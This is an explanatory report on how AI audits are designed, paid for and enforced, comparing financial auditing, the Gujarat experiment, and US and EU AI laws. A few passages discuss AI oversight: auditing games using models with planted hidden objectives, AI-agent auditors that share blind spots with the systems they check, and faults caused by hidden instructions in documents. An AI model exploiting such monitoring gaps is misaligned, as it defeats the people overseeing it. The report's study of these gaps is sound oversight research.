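Many of the methods needed for the top levels do not yet exist in a usable form. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of how a company uses its computing power, so that the company cannot train a large model in secret. Brundage and colleagues describe this as technically challenging. AAL-4 would add hardware that certifies what it has run, and destructive tests on samples of that hardware to look for tampering. They report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried a related technology, running evaluations inside secure hardware, but only on small systems not in commercial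 use.

Brundage and colleagues called the estimated dates for both levels uncertain, and the dates depended on large investments starting soon. They think AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. For now, a company that advertised AAL-4 assurance would be claiming something auditors do not know how to provide.

### The expectation gap

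Accountants have long worried about the "expectation gap", the difference between what readers think an audit guarantees and what the auditor has concluded. A clean opinion on a company's accounts does not guarantee that the company is sound or free of fraud, but many people think it does.

The gap is likely to be wider for AI because people want to know whether a system is safe, which depends on what it will do in the future. The Institute for Future Initiatives gives the example of an auditor who issues an unqualified opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI system, which then causes an accident. The auditor may have tested the system carefully against suitable criteria without encountering the situation in which it failed, but that would be hard to explain to an injured passenger if the report had called the car "safe".

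Readers can also apply a sound conclusion to something the audit didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give the example of an audit that finds a company's flagship product well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined. Readers make the same error if they assume that parts which passed separate audits will be safe together.

Auditors can narrow the gap by writing conclusions that are hard to misread. A conclusion for Pennard might read: "Between January and June, version 3.2 selected women for office jobs at 0.91 times the rate for men, above the agreed minimum of 0.8. We did not test warehouse jobs, or differences by age or disability." Pennard's marketing department would probably quote only the first sentence, so the auditor should require Pennard to publish both sentences together.

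## Who may audit: independence, qualifications and payment

Pennard pays its auditor, so an auditor who insists that it publish both sentences may not be hired again next year. Pennard could probably find someone willing to leave the warehouse jobs out altogether. Financial auditors have always worked under this pressure, and lawmakers have written many rules to limit it.

### The rules for financial auditors

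In the United States, only a licensed accounting firm may sign the opinion on a listed company's accounts. An individual accountant has to study accounting, pass a national exam and work under supervision before a state grants a licence.

Other rules limit the auditor's ties to the client. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so a partner who upset Enron's managers risked losing more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act therefore barred audit firms from selling certain services to listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial systems. The ban also stops auditors from checking their own work.

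Under the same Act, the lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. An audit committee, made up of directors who are not managers, has the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor, so the finance chief can't dismiss the person who checks their figures.

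The company still pays the auditor, and the audit committee sits on the company's own board. Partners rotate, but the firm can keep the client for decades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former heads of the American securities regulator urged Congress to make companies change audit firms, and that Congress declined. The European Union does require it, generally after ten years. The paper also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

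A rough calculation shows how much an audit firm can gain from a false report. Suppose the firm makes $20,000 a year from Pennard and expects to keep the work for five more years. If an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing Pennard by 50 percentage points, reporting honestly would cost the firm about $50,000 on average. If a regulator caught one false report in 20, the firm would have to lose $1 million each time it was caught before lying stopped being profitable. If the regulator caught one in five, $250,000 would be enough. Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report for any amount, but a client can look for one who would sign.

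### Accountants, certifiers and credentials in IT auditing

Only licensed accounting firms may issue SOC 2 reports, though their teams can include IT specialists. The profession's independence code applies, so a firm that designed a company's controls could not also give an opinion on them. But the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on partner rotation and audit committees cover audits of listed companies' accounts, not SOC 2 work, so a company's managers can choose the SOC 2 auditor themselves, even on price.

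For ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, the auditor works for a certification company. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. An accredited certifier can't sell advice on the management systems it certifies. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a customer who sees a certificate should check whether the certifier is accredited.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for companies that certify others against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. One requirement is that their audit teams understand AI. These certifiers still examine management systems, so a certifier could be well qualified to review Pennard's risk register and not know how to test its screener.

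Individuals can also earn credentials. ISACA, the professional association behind COBIT, has long offered one for IT auditors, which requires an exam and several years of experience. In 2025 it added Advanced in AI Audit, for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques. Passing it is reasonable evidence that an auditor knows what drift is, but weaker evidence that they would find it in Pennard's model, and it has no effect on who pays them.

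### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the client no longer chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of factories likely to pollute heavily. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state's pollution board.

The system's rules already included several safeguards that financial auditing relies on. Auditors needed relevant degrees, and the board recertified each team every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors. The price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

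All 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions took part in the two-year experiment. 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes, gives the number under the new system as 233, and the researchers chose them at random. The new system made four changes:

- Each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
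- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each reading had a 20 per cent chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, judged by the repeats.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end of the study, the agencies also repeated readings at a random sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

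Under the old system, in which the factory was the auditor's customer, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, often only just. The new system, which ended that relationship, cut the rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and these same auditors reported more honestly under the new one.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If the readings followed a bell curve, that would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the board kept its harshest penalties for them and would now receive more reliable reports.

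The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes.

### What carries over to AI

Pennard's auditor has the same incentive to please the client as auditors in Gujarat had. Degrees, recertification and rotation did not prevent widespread false reporting there, so credentials for AI auditors probably won't be enough either. But Gujarat's system was very corrupt to begin with, and the same reforms might achieve less where auditors have more to fear from lawsuits or a damaged reputation.

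Repeat checks would be the easiest change to copy. A second auditor could rerun the bias test on the same version of Pennard's screener, using the same applications, and should get nearly the same impact ratio. It is much harder to repeat a judgement, such as whether a developer took the risk of cyberattacks seriously enough. A regulator might check auditors' work on such questions by planting faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic's auditing games similarly used models with planted hidden objectives, though to test auditing methods rather than to police auditors.

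Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors. It might work for audits of résumé screeners, since many firms could learn to calculate an impact ratio. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, though, and a random draw could assign one with expertise in biology to an audit mainly about cybersecurity. Changing auditors often would also expose each developer's secrets to more people.

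A flat fee suited Gujarat because the work was standard, with three visits of about a day each. AI audits vary far more in size, and a flat fee would tempt the auditor of a complicated system to do the minimum. The fee would have to rise with the size of the job, and someone other than the developer would have to set it.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, supports central payment. Its June 2026 proposal, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on any single developer. Pooled funding would work only if contributions were compulsory, because if a developer could stop paying after a bad report, the pool would have the same weakness as an ordinary fee. Illinois and California still let companies pay their own auditors.

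### California's register of auditors

California's AB 1405 is the more concrete of the two laws the governor signed in September 2026. Its enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public register of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

The ban is narrower than the Transparency Coalition's summary suggests. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checked Pennard's controls against California's discrimination rules would have to register. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, so a researcher who measured the screener's accuracy out of curiosity probably would not have to register.

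Registering is also much easier than getting a licence. An applicant gives the agency its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. There is no exam or minimum experience requirement. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering anyone. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement.

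The independence rules resemble those in finance, with some gaps:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as one.
- It may not evaluate anything it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
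- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Under the enacted law, Pennard's auditor could apply for a job at Pennard days after signing the report. The law also has no equivalent of partner rotation or the audit committee, though the agency can adopt further standards.

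Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Following those standards also satisfies the law's rules on what a report must contain, as long as the report covers the required subject matter. This spares accountants from having to follow two overlapping sets of rules. It also gives accounting firms an advantage over specialist AI auditors, who have no older standards to rely on.

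### Independent verification organisations

California's other law, SB 813, deals with the smaller group of auditors that the state designates as independent verification organisations (IVOs) because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them, and when it will suspend or end a designation. It must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

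The agency must consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from the company at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an IVO could still favor the company in the hope of being hired again, which was probably the bigger problem in Gujarat.

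Nobody has to hire an IVO. Earlier versions of the law gave companies a reason to, and under one of them, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its system. Under the enacted law, an audit under an identified standard is only relevant evidence in a lawsuit and does not settle the case. A later version, from June 2026, would have created a commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to write them for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The legislature dropped the commission and gave the work to the agency and its working groups.

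Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors, which could produce a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. Another Virginia law, SB 384, requires officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible (DLA Piper, 2026). A licence could go further than California's register if the state rejected incompetent applicants.

### Whether the profession or the requirement should come first

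California has written rules for AI auditors but requires very few AI audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, none of its bills requiring independent AI audits had become law by July 2026. At least four had contained such a requirement in an earlier version. The committee thinks the main obstacle was the lack of an agreed system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

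In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. It preferred impact assessments, which companies can do themselves. Other trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent". These groups have a point, because if the law requires audits before anyone agrees on what a good one includes, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company and both claim to have done the job properly.

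Supporters reply that demand will create the supply of auditors. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the Senate committee that people move to fill new markets and that a register would help them do so. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly argues that the Illinois law gives developers and auditors until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement itself should encourage expertise and standards to develop.

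The history of financial auditing gives each side some support. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers*, a newspaper column by two founders of an AI assurance company, credits the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 with building a profession around the companies that sold shares. But New York had begun licensing public accountants in 1896, so Congress was relying on a profession that already existed. The legal requirement did help to produce auditing standards, but only after a large fraud had shown why they were needed. In 1938 it emerged that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had neither inspected the inventory nor written to the customers, because normal practice did not require it. Accountants then made both checks standard, and they adopted a general set of auditing standards about a decade later.

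Demand for audits seems to produce auditors faster than standards. New York City's hiring law is a recent example. It required bias audits when there was no profession to do them and hardly any method beyond the impact ratio. Firms soon offered to do the work, but the law did not lead to an agreed standard for doing it well.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards" in Illinois

The Illinois law will test both arguments. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same requirement in the enacted version. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules for auditing accounts. They cover how to check warehouse stock, but not how to check whether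 a developer properly tested a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

A court might read the phrase more loosely, to mean whatever competent auditors of AI developers usually do. But in 2028 the first auditors will have very little established practice to cite. California avoided this problem by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

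The accountants' standards for other kinds of assurance work fit better. They explain how to plan an examination of whether a company met stated requirements, collect evidence and report the result. This may be enough for much of the work, because the Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out. If the developer promises in its framework to test for cyberattack skills before every release, an auditor can look for the test and its date. If it promises only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice, the auditor has nothing to check, because the developer keeps that promise whether or not it asks anyone.

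When the Illinois bill was in committee, a state senator complained that nothing in it would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who could do the audits. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules would presumably exclude the neighbour, but Illinois has no licence or register for these auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

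*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* argues that no existing group is quite ready to do these audits. The large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework, but they have not yet combined that skill with knowledge of frontier models. The specialist laboratories have that knowledge, but they test models rather than check compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The column says the law forbids those relationships, which may overstate the rule, since the bill text prohibits a financial interest and an unpaid research project might not be one. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* quotes a manager at the accountants' own institute who thinks accountants are well placed to do AI audits. She may be right about the procedures, but accountants would need help with the models, so joint teams will quite possibly do the first audits.

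The BSA objected again after California's laws passed. It wanted the state to build on national and international standards rather than create a separate system (MLex, 2026). Fragmentation is a real problem, because a developer could face different audit rules in several states. But waiting for shared standards could take years, as it has with the European Union's AI standards. In any case, the largest developers' first audits under Illinois law are due a year before California has to open its register.

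### When the auditor is an AI agent

Rules about shares, jobs and fees are written for auditors who are people or firms. Auditors increasingly use AI agents in their audits, and an agent with none of these ties can still make the same mistakes as the system it checks. For example, if Pennard's auditor used an agent built on the same language model as the screener, the agent and the screener would overlook some of the same problems.

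In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading independence instead of treating it as something an auditor either has or lacks. Besides grading the evidence by who could have altered it, they grade the auditor on two other scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting |
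| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model |
| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | No trained component; or fixed checks that anyone can repeat |

An ordinary financial auditor would score 2 on the first scale, as would the auditors that Illinois requires. The auditors in Gujarat's new system would score almost 3.

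The case for the second scale is mathematical. If the screener and the auditing agent each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss it = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10 and no correlation, both miss one fault in 100. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5 in 100. With a correlation of 1, they both miss 10 in 100, the same as with no auditor. Correlation also limits the benefit of adding agents, because *n* agents are equivalent to only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine language models from seven families, used to grade text, that was equivalent to only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

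One study calculated how often different kinds of audit would find and report a fault that the audited agent had missed. For a fault caused by hidden instructions in a document, the rate was 8.9 per cent for an outside firm using the same model as the audited company and 51.6 per cent for an internal team using unrelated technology. If these figures are right, an independent firm can be a worse choice than the company's own staff.

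These figures rest on assumed rates: an agent using the same model shares 90 per cent of its misses with the audited system, and an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds, against 90 per cent for an outside firm. If the internal team reported only 10 per cent, its advantage would disappear. Someone would have to measure these rates in real audits before relying on the comparison.

Under the proposal, an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit would get 0 if the auditor ran the company's own model on the company's unverified reports, even if a regulator had appointed the auditor. Because the overall grade can hide a lot, the auditor must also report all three grades. A named person with the authority to withhold the opinion must sign it.

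Pennard's auditor may not know whether its software shares a model with the screener, because the seller may not disclose which model it uses. In that case Ghanem and Al-Bander would allow a grade of at most 1 on the second scale.

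## Penalties for audited companies

Rules on auditor independence do little good if Pennard can skip the audit or lie to its auditor without consequence. A company may also have an honest audit and fail it. Lawmakers have to decide how severely to punish each of these, and they have made different choices in AI laws than in securities law.

### Financial audits

A listed American company that skips its audit can't file a valid annual report. The stock exchange may then remove its shares from trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, can revoke their registration.

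Failing an audit is not in itself an offence. If a material error turns up after publication, the company has to restate its accounts, withdrawing the old figures and publishing corrected ones. An honest restatement need not lead to a fine, though the share price often falls and shareholders may sue. If misconduct caused the error, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to repay any bonuses they received in the 12 months after the company issued the faulty accounts.

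Lying carries the heaviest penalties. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its annual reports. Knowingly certifying a false one can bring up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, rising to 20 years and $5 million if done wilfully. A separate SEC rule forbids directors and officers to mislead the auditor. Convictions are not easy to get, because prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud.

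### IT audits

Pennard faces no legal fine for a bad SOC 2 report, but an employer who reads it may choose another supplier. If Pennard has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and its auditors find a serious fault, the certifier will set a deadline for correcting it, and may suspend or withdraw the certificate if Pennard misses the deadline.

Data protection law provides the heavier penalties, but regulators impose them for weak security, usually after a breach, and not for the audit result. In the European Union, a company with inadequate security risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits double for breaking the basic principles of data protection. In 2025 Britain's regulator fined Advanced Computer Software, which supplies IT to the health service, £3.07 million after hackers got in through a customer account protected only by a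 password, a weakness that an ordinary IT audit checks for.

### Illinois: who needs an audit

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires yearly outside audits of "large frontier developers". The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, so a model with 500 billion weights trained on 34 trillion tokens would be just over the threshold. Pennard is far below both thresholds, but the supplier of its language model might exceed both.

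The computing threshold can miss capable models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement, adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. The Illinois audit concerns a developer's frontier models, so an auditor could have no duty to examine a powerful model just below the threshold.

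The first audits are due in 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor checks whether the developer has met several requirements:

- It has published a safety framework covering ten topics, such as how it secures unreleased models, and has followed it.
- It has published a report on each new frontier model.
- It has regularly sent the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
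- It has not misled anyone about "catastrophic risk".

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The audit would not cover other harms, such as a model unfairly rejecting a million job applicants.

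### Illinois: access, report and fines

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Financial auditors keep detailed working papers so that others can check how they reached their opinion. This would be difficult for an auditor who had to leave their notes behind.

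The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and how to improve. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must explain the methods used and the information reviewed, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", so the first auditors will have to set their own thresholds.

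Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It may make the same redactions if state officials ask for access to the report.

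The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The fines apply to a developer that has no audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a serious safety incident or breaks its own framework. Nobody else can sue under the Act. From January 2027, the emergency agency can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts.

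Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promises to test every model for six months before release risks a fine if it stops after five.

California and New York have similar laws that don't require an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million in California. In New York, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

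Federal law may eventually replace some of these state rules. The Illinois Act lets developers comply by following a federal standard that requires equivalent audits, if the state has designated it. The president's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review of new models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois Act more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two state laws, which the federal government had not challenged by July. In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would reach Illinois's $1 million limit in four days. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it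 before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### The EU AI Act: who checks a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk system. Hiring software is high-risk, but Pennard could do the assessment itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documents to see whether the screener meets the requirements on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security.
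3. It checks that the screener's design and the plan for monitoring it match those documents.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that European law requires on many products, and enters the screener in an EU database.

Nobody independent takes part, so this isn't an audit as accountants define it. An authority may ask to see the documents later, but Pennard can start selling without waiting for it.

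Some systems need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a European government has authorised for this work. These systems include biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose developers have not fully applied harmonised standards, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documents, can ask for further tests, and may examine the training data. It can demand access to the model only after trying other reasonable means. Its certificates last four or five years, depending on the type of system, and it audits periodically during that time.

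Amendments that took effect in July 2026 change who chooses the assessor in some cases. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission's AI Office is responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, but the developer still pays that body directly, whereas the reformers in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid.

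The amendments also confirm that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of the harmonised standards for those requirements were still in draft in October.

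The postponement of the high-risk rules leaves a further gap. The rules take effect for hiring software on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Pennard could therefore release a new screener in November 2027 and sell it unassessed for years if it didn't change the design. Replacing the rented language model might well count as a significant change, so the exemption could end when the supplier retires the old model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

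### The EU AI Act: fines and powers

The maximum fine depends on the breach:

- For using AI in a prohibited way, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly as a result, it is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.
- For breaking most other duties, including selling a high-risk system without a conformity assessment, it is €15 million or 3 per cent.
- For giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or national authority that asked for it, it is €7.5 million or 1 per cent, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out.

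The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. If Pennard had 100 employees and a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for skipping the assessment would be €600,000. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. Except for prohibited uses, the amendments extend the lower limits to somewhat larger companies, generally those with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of no more than €150 million.

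The Act doesn't require an outside audit of general-purpose models, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself. *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers that intentionally or negligently break the rules for these models.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including Pennard's. If the supplier launched a screener based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise that system instead. The office's inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms during an inspection. The office can also appoint outside auditors and recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. If a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order, the office can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. For a company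 with an annual turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be about €4 million a day.

### New York City's daily fines

Local Law 144 sets much smaller penalties. An employer pays up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, then between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. A supermarket that used Pennard's screener for 30 days without an audit could owe up to $44,000 ($500 + 29 × $1,500).

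Employers must also tell applicants that they use such a tool, and each failure to give notice is a separate violation. If the supermarket failed to tell 10,000 applicants, its fines could in theory approach $15 million. Pennard would owe no fines, because these duties fall on employers and employment agencies, but it might lose the supermarket as a customer.

The three laws compare as follows:

| | Illinois Act | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Local Law 144 |
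|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Selling a system for a listed use, such as hiring, or in certain regulated products | Using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city |
| Duty | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | Self-assessment, or a notified body for some systems | Independent bias audit, no more than a year old |
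| Enforcer | State attorney general | National authorities or the AI Office | City consumer and worker protection department |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | $500, then $1,500 per violation |

### Skipping, failing and lying under the AI laws

Under all three laws, a company can be fined for skipping a required audit or assessment. This is the easiest breach to punish because an authority only has to show that the company needed one and did not have it.

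The consequences of failing an AI audit differ greatly by jurisdiction. In New York, an employer whose tool has a very low impact ratio still complies once it publishes the figure. In Europe, a developer that needs a notified body's certificate can't lawfully sell its system without one, but is fined only if it sells the system anyway.

In Illinois, an unfavourable audit report is not itself a violation, but the conduct it describes may be. If the auditor finds that a developer released a model without the tests it had promised in its framework, the attorney general can seek a fine for the missing tests and use the report as evidence. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". This risk gives developers an incentive to hire auditors who write vaguely. Reports would probably become less frank if prosecutors sought a fine for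 every fault disclosed in them.

The AI laws differ most from securities law in how they punish lying to an auditor. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for misleading a notified body, as a percentage of turnover, is a third of the maximum for skipping the assessment. An authority could still fine the company for any violation the lie concealed, but the Act carries no prison sentences. The Illinois Act has no separate offence of deceiving an auditor. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about following their own frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prohibition seems broad enough to cover statements to an auditor. If an engineer falsely told the auditor that the company had run a dangerous-capability test, the company could probably be liable, but the engineer would not be.

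Withholding evidence from an auditor is harder to penalize under the Illinois Act. The Act entitles the auditor to the material they need, but it doesn't list refusing access among the grounds on which the attorney general can seek a fine. The state could argue that an audit without that access doesn't meet the Act's requirements. A court might agree, but the developer could reasonably argue that it had hired an auditor and received a signed report.

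Local Law 144 has no specific penalty for lying to the auditor. An employer that left 500 rejected women out of its data would publish a false ratio. To penalize the employer under this law, the city would have to argue that the audit did not qualify as a bias audit. Other laws, such as those against fraud or deceptive advertising, might apply to lies under any of these regimes.

### Enforcement in New York

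New York has the longest record of the three, and a poor one. For a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for audit reports from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the automated tools. The researchers called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, uses no automated tool, or has decided that it falls outside the law's narrow definition.

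In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. State investigators found 17 potential violations at 32 companies. The city department had reviewed the same companies and found one problem. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful, but a few borderline cases would not explain such a large difference.

The department relied mainly on complaints, and had received two about these tools in roughly two years. When the state auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. Even if every call were routed correctly, the department would miss most violations, because an applicant rejected by Pennard's screener usually learns that it was used only if the employer gives her the notice the law requires. An employer that ignores the whole law is therefore the least likely to attract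 a complaint. The department promised improvements after the audit.

### Enforcement in Europe

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed the first fine, of €120 million, on X in December 2025. It found that X had misled users by selling "verified" blue ticks without meaningfully checking who the buyers were, kept an archive of advertisements that fell short of the rules, and obstructed researchers' access to public data.

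The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before the first audit reports existed, so the fine was not a response to an audit. A negative audit opinion does not lead to a fine by itself. The platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, and it can reasonably expect to do this before facing any fine. Auditors gave 35 negative overall opinions in the first two rounds, most of which had not been followed by a fine by the end of 2025. Many of the faults behind these opinions were minor, and the Commission may still use the reports in cases that take years.

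Enforcement of the AI Act has only begun. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

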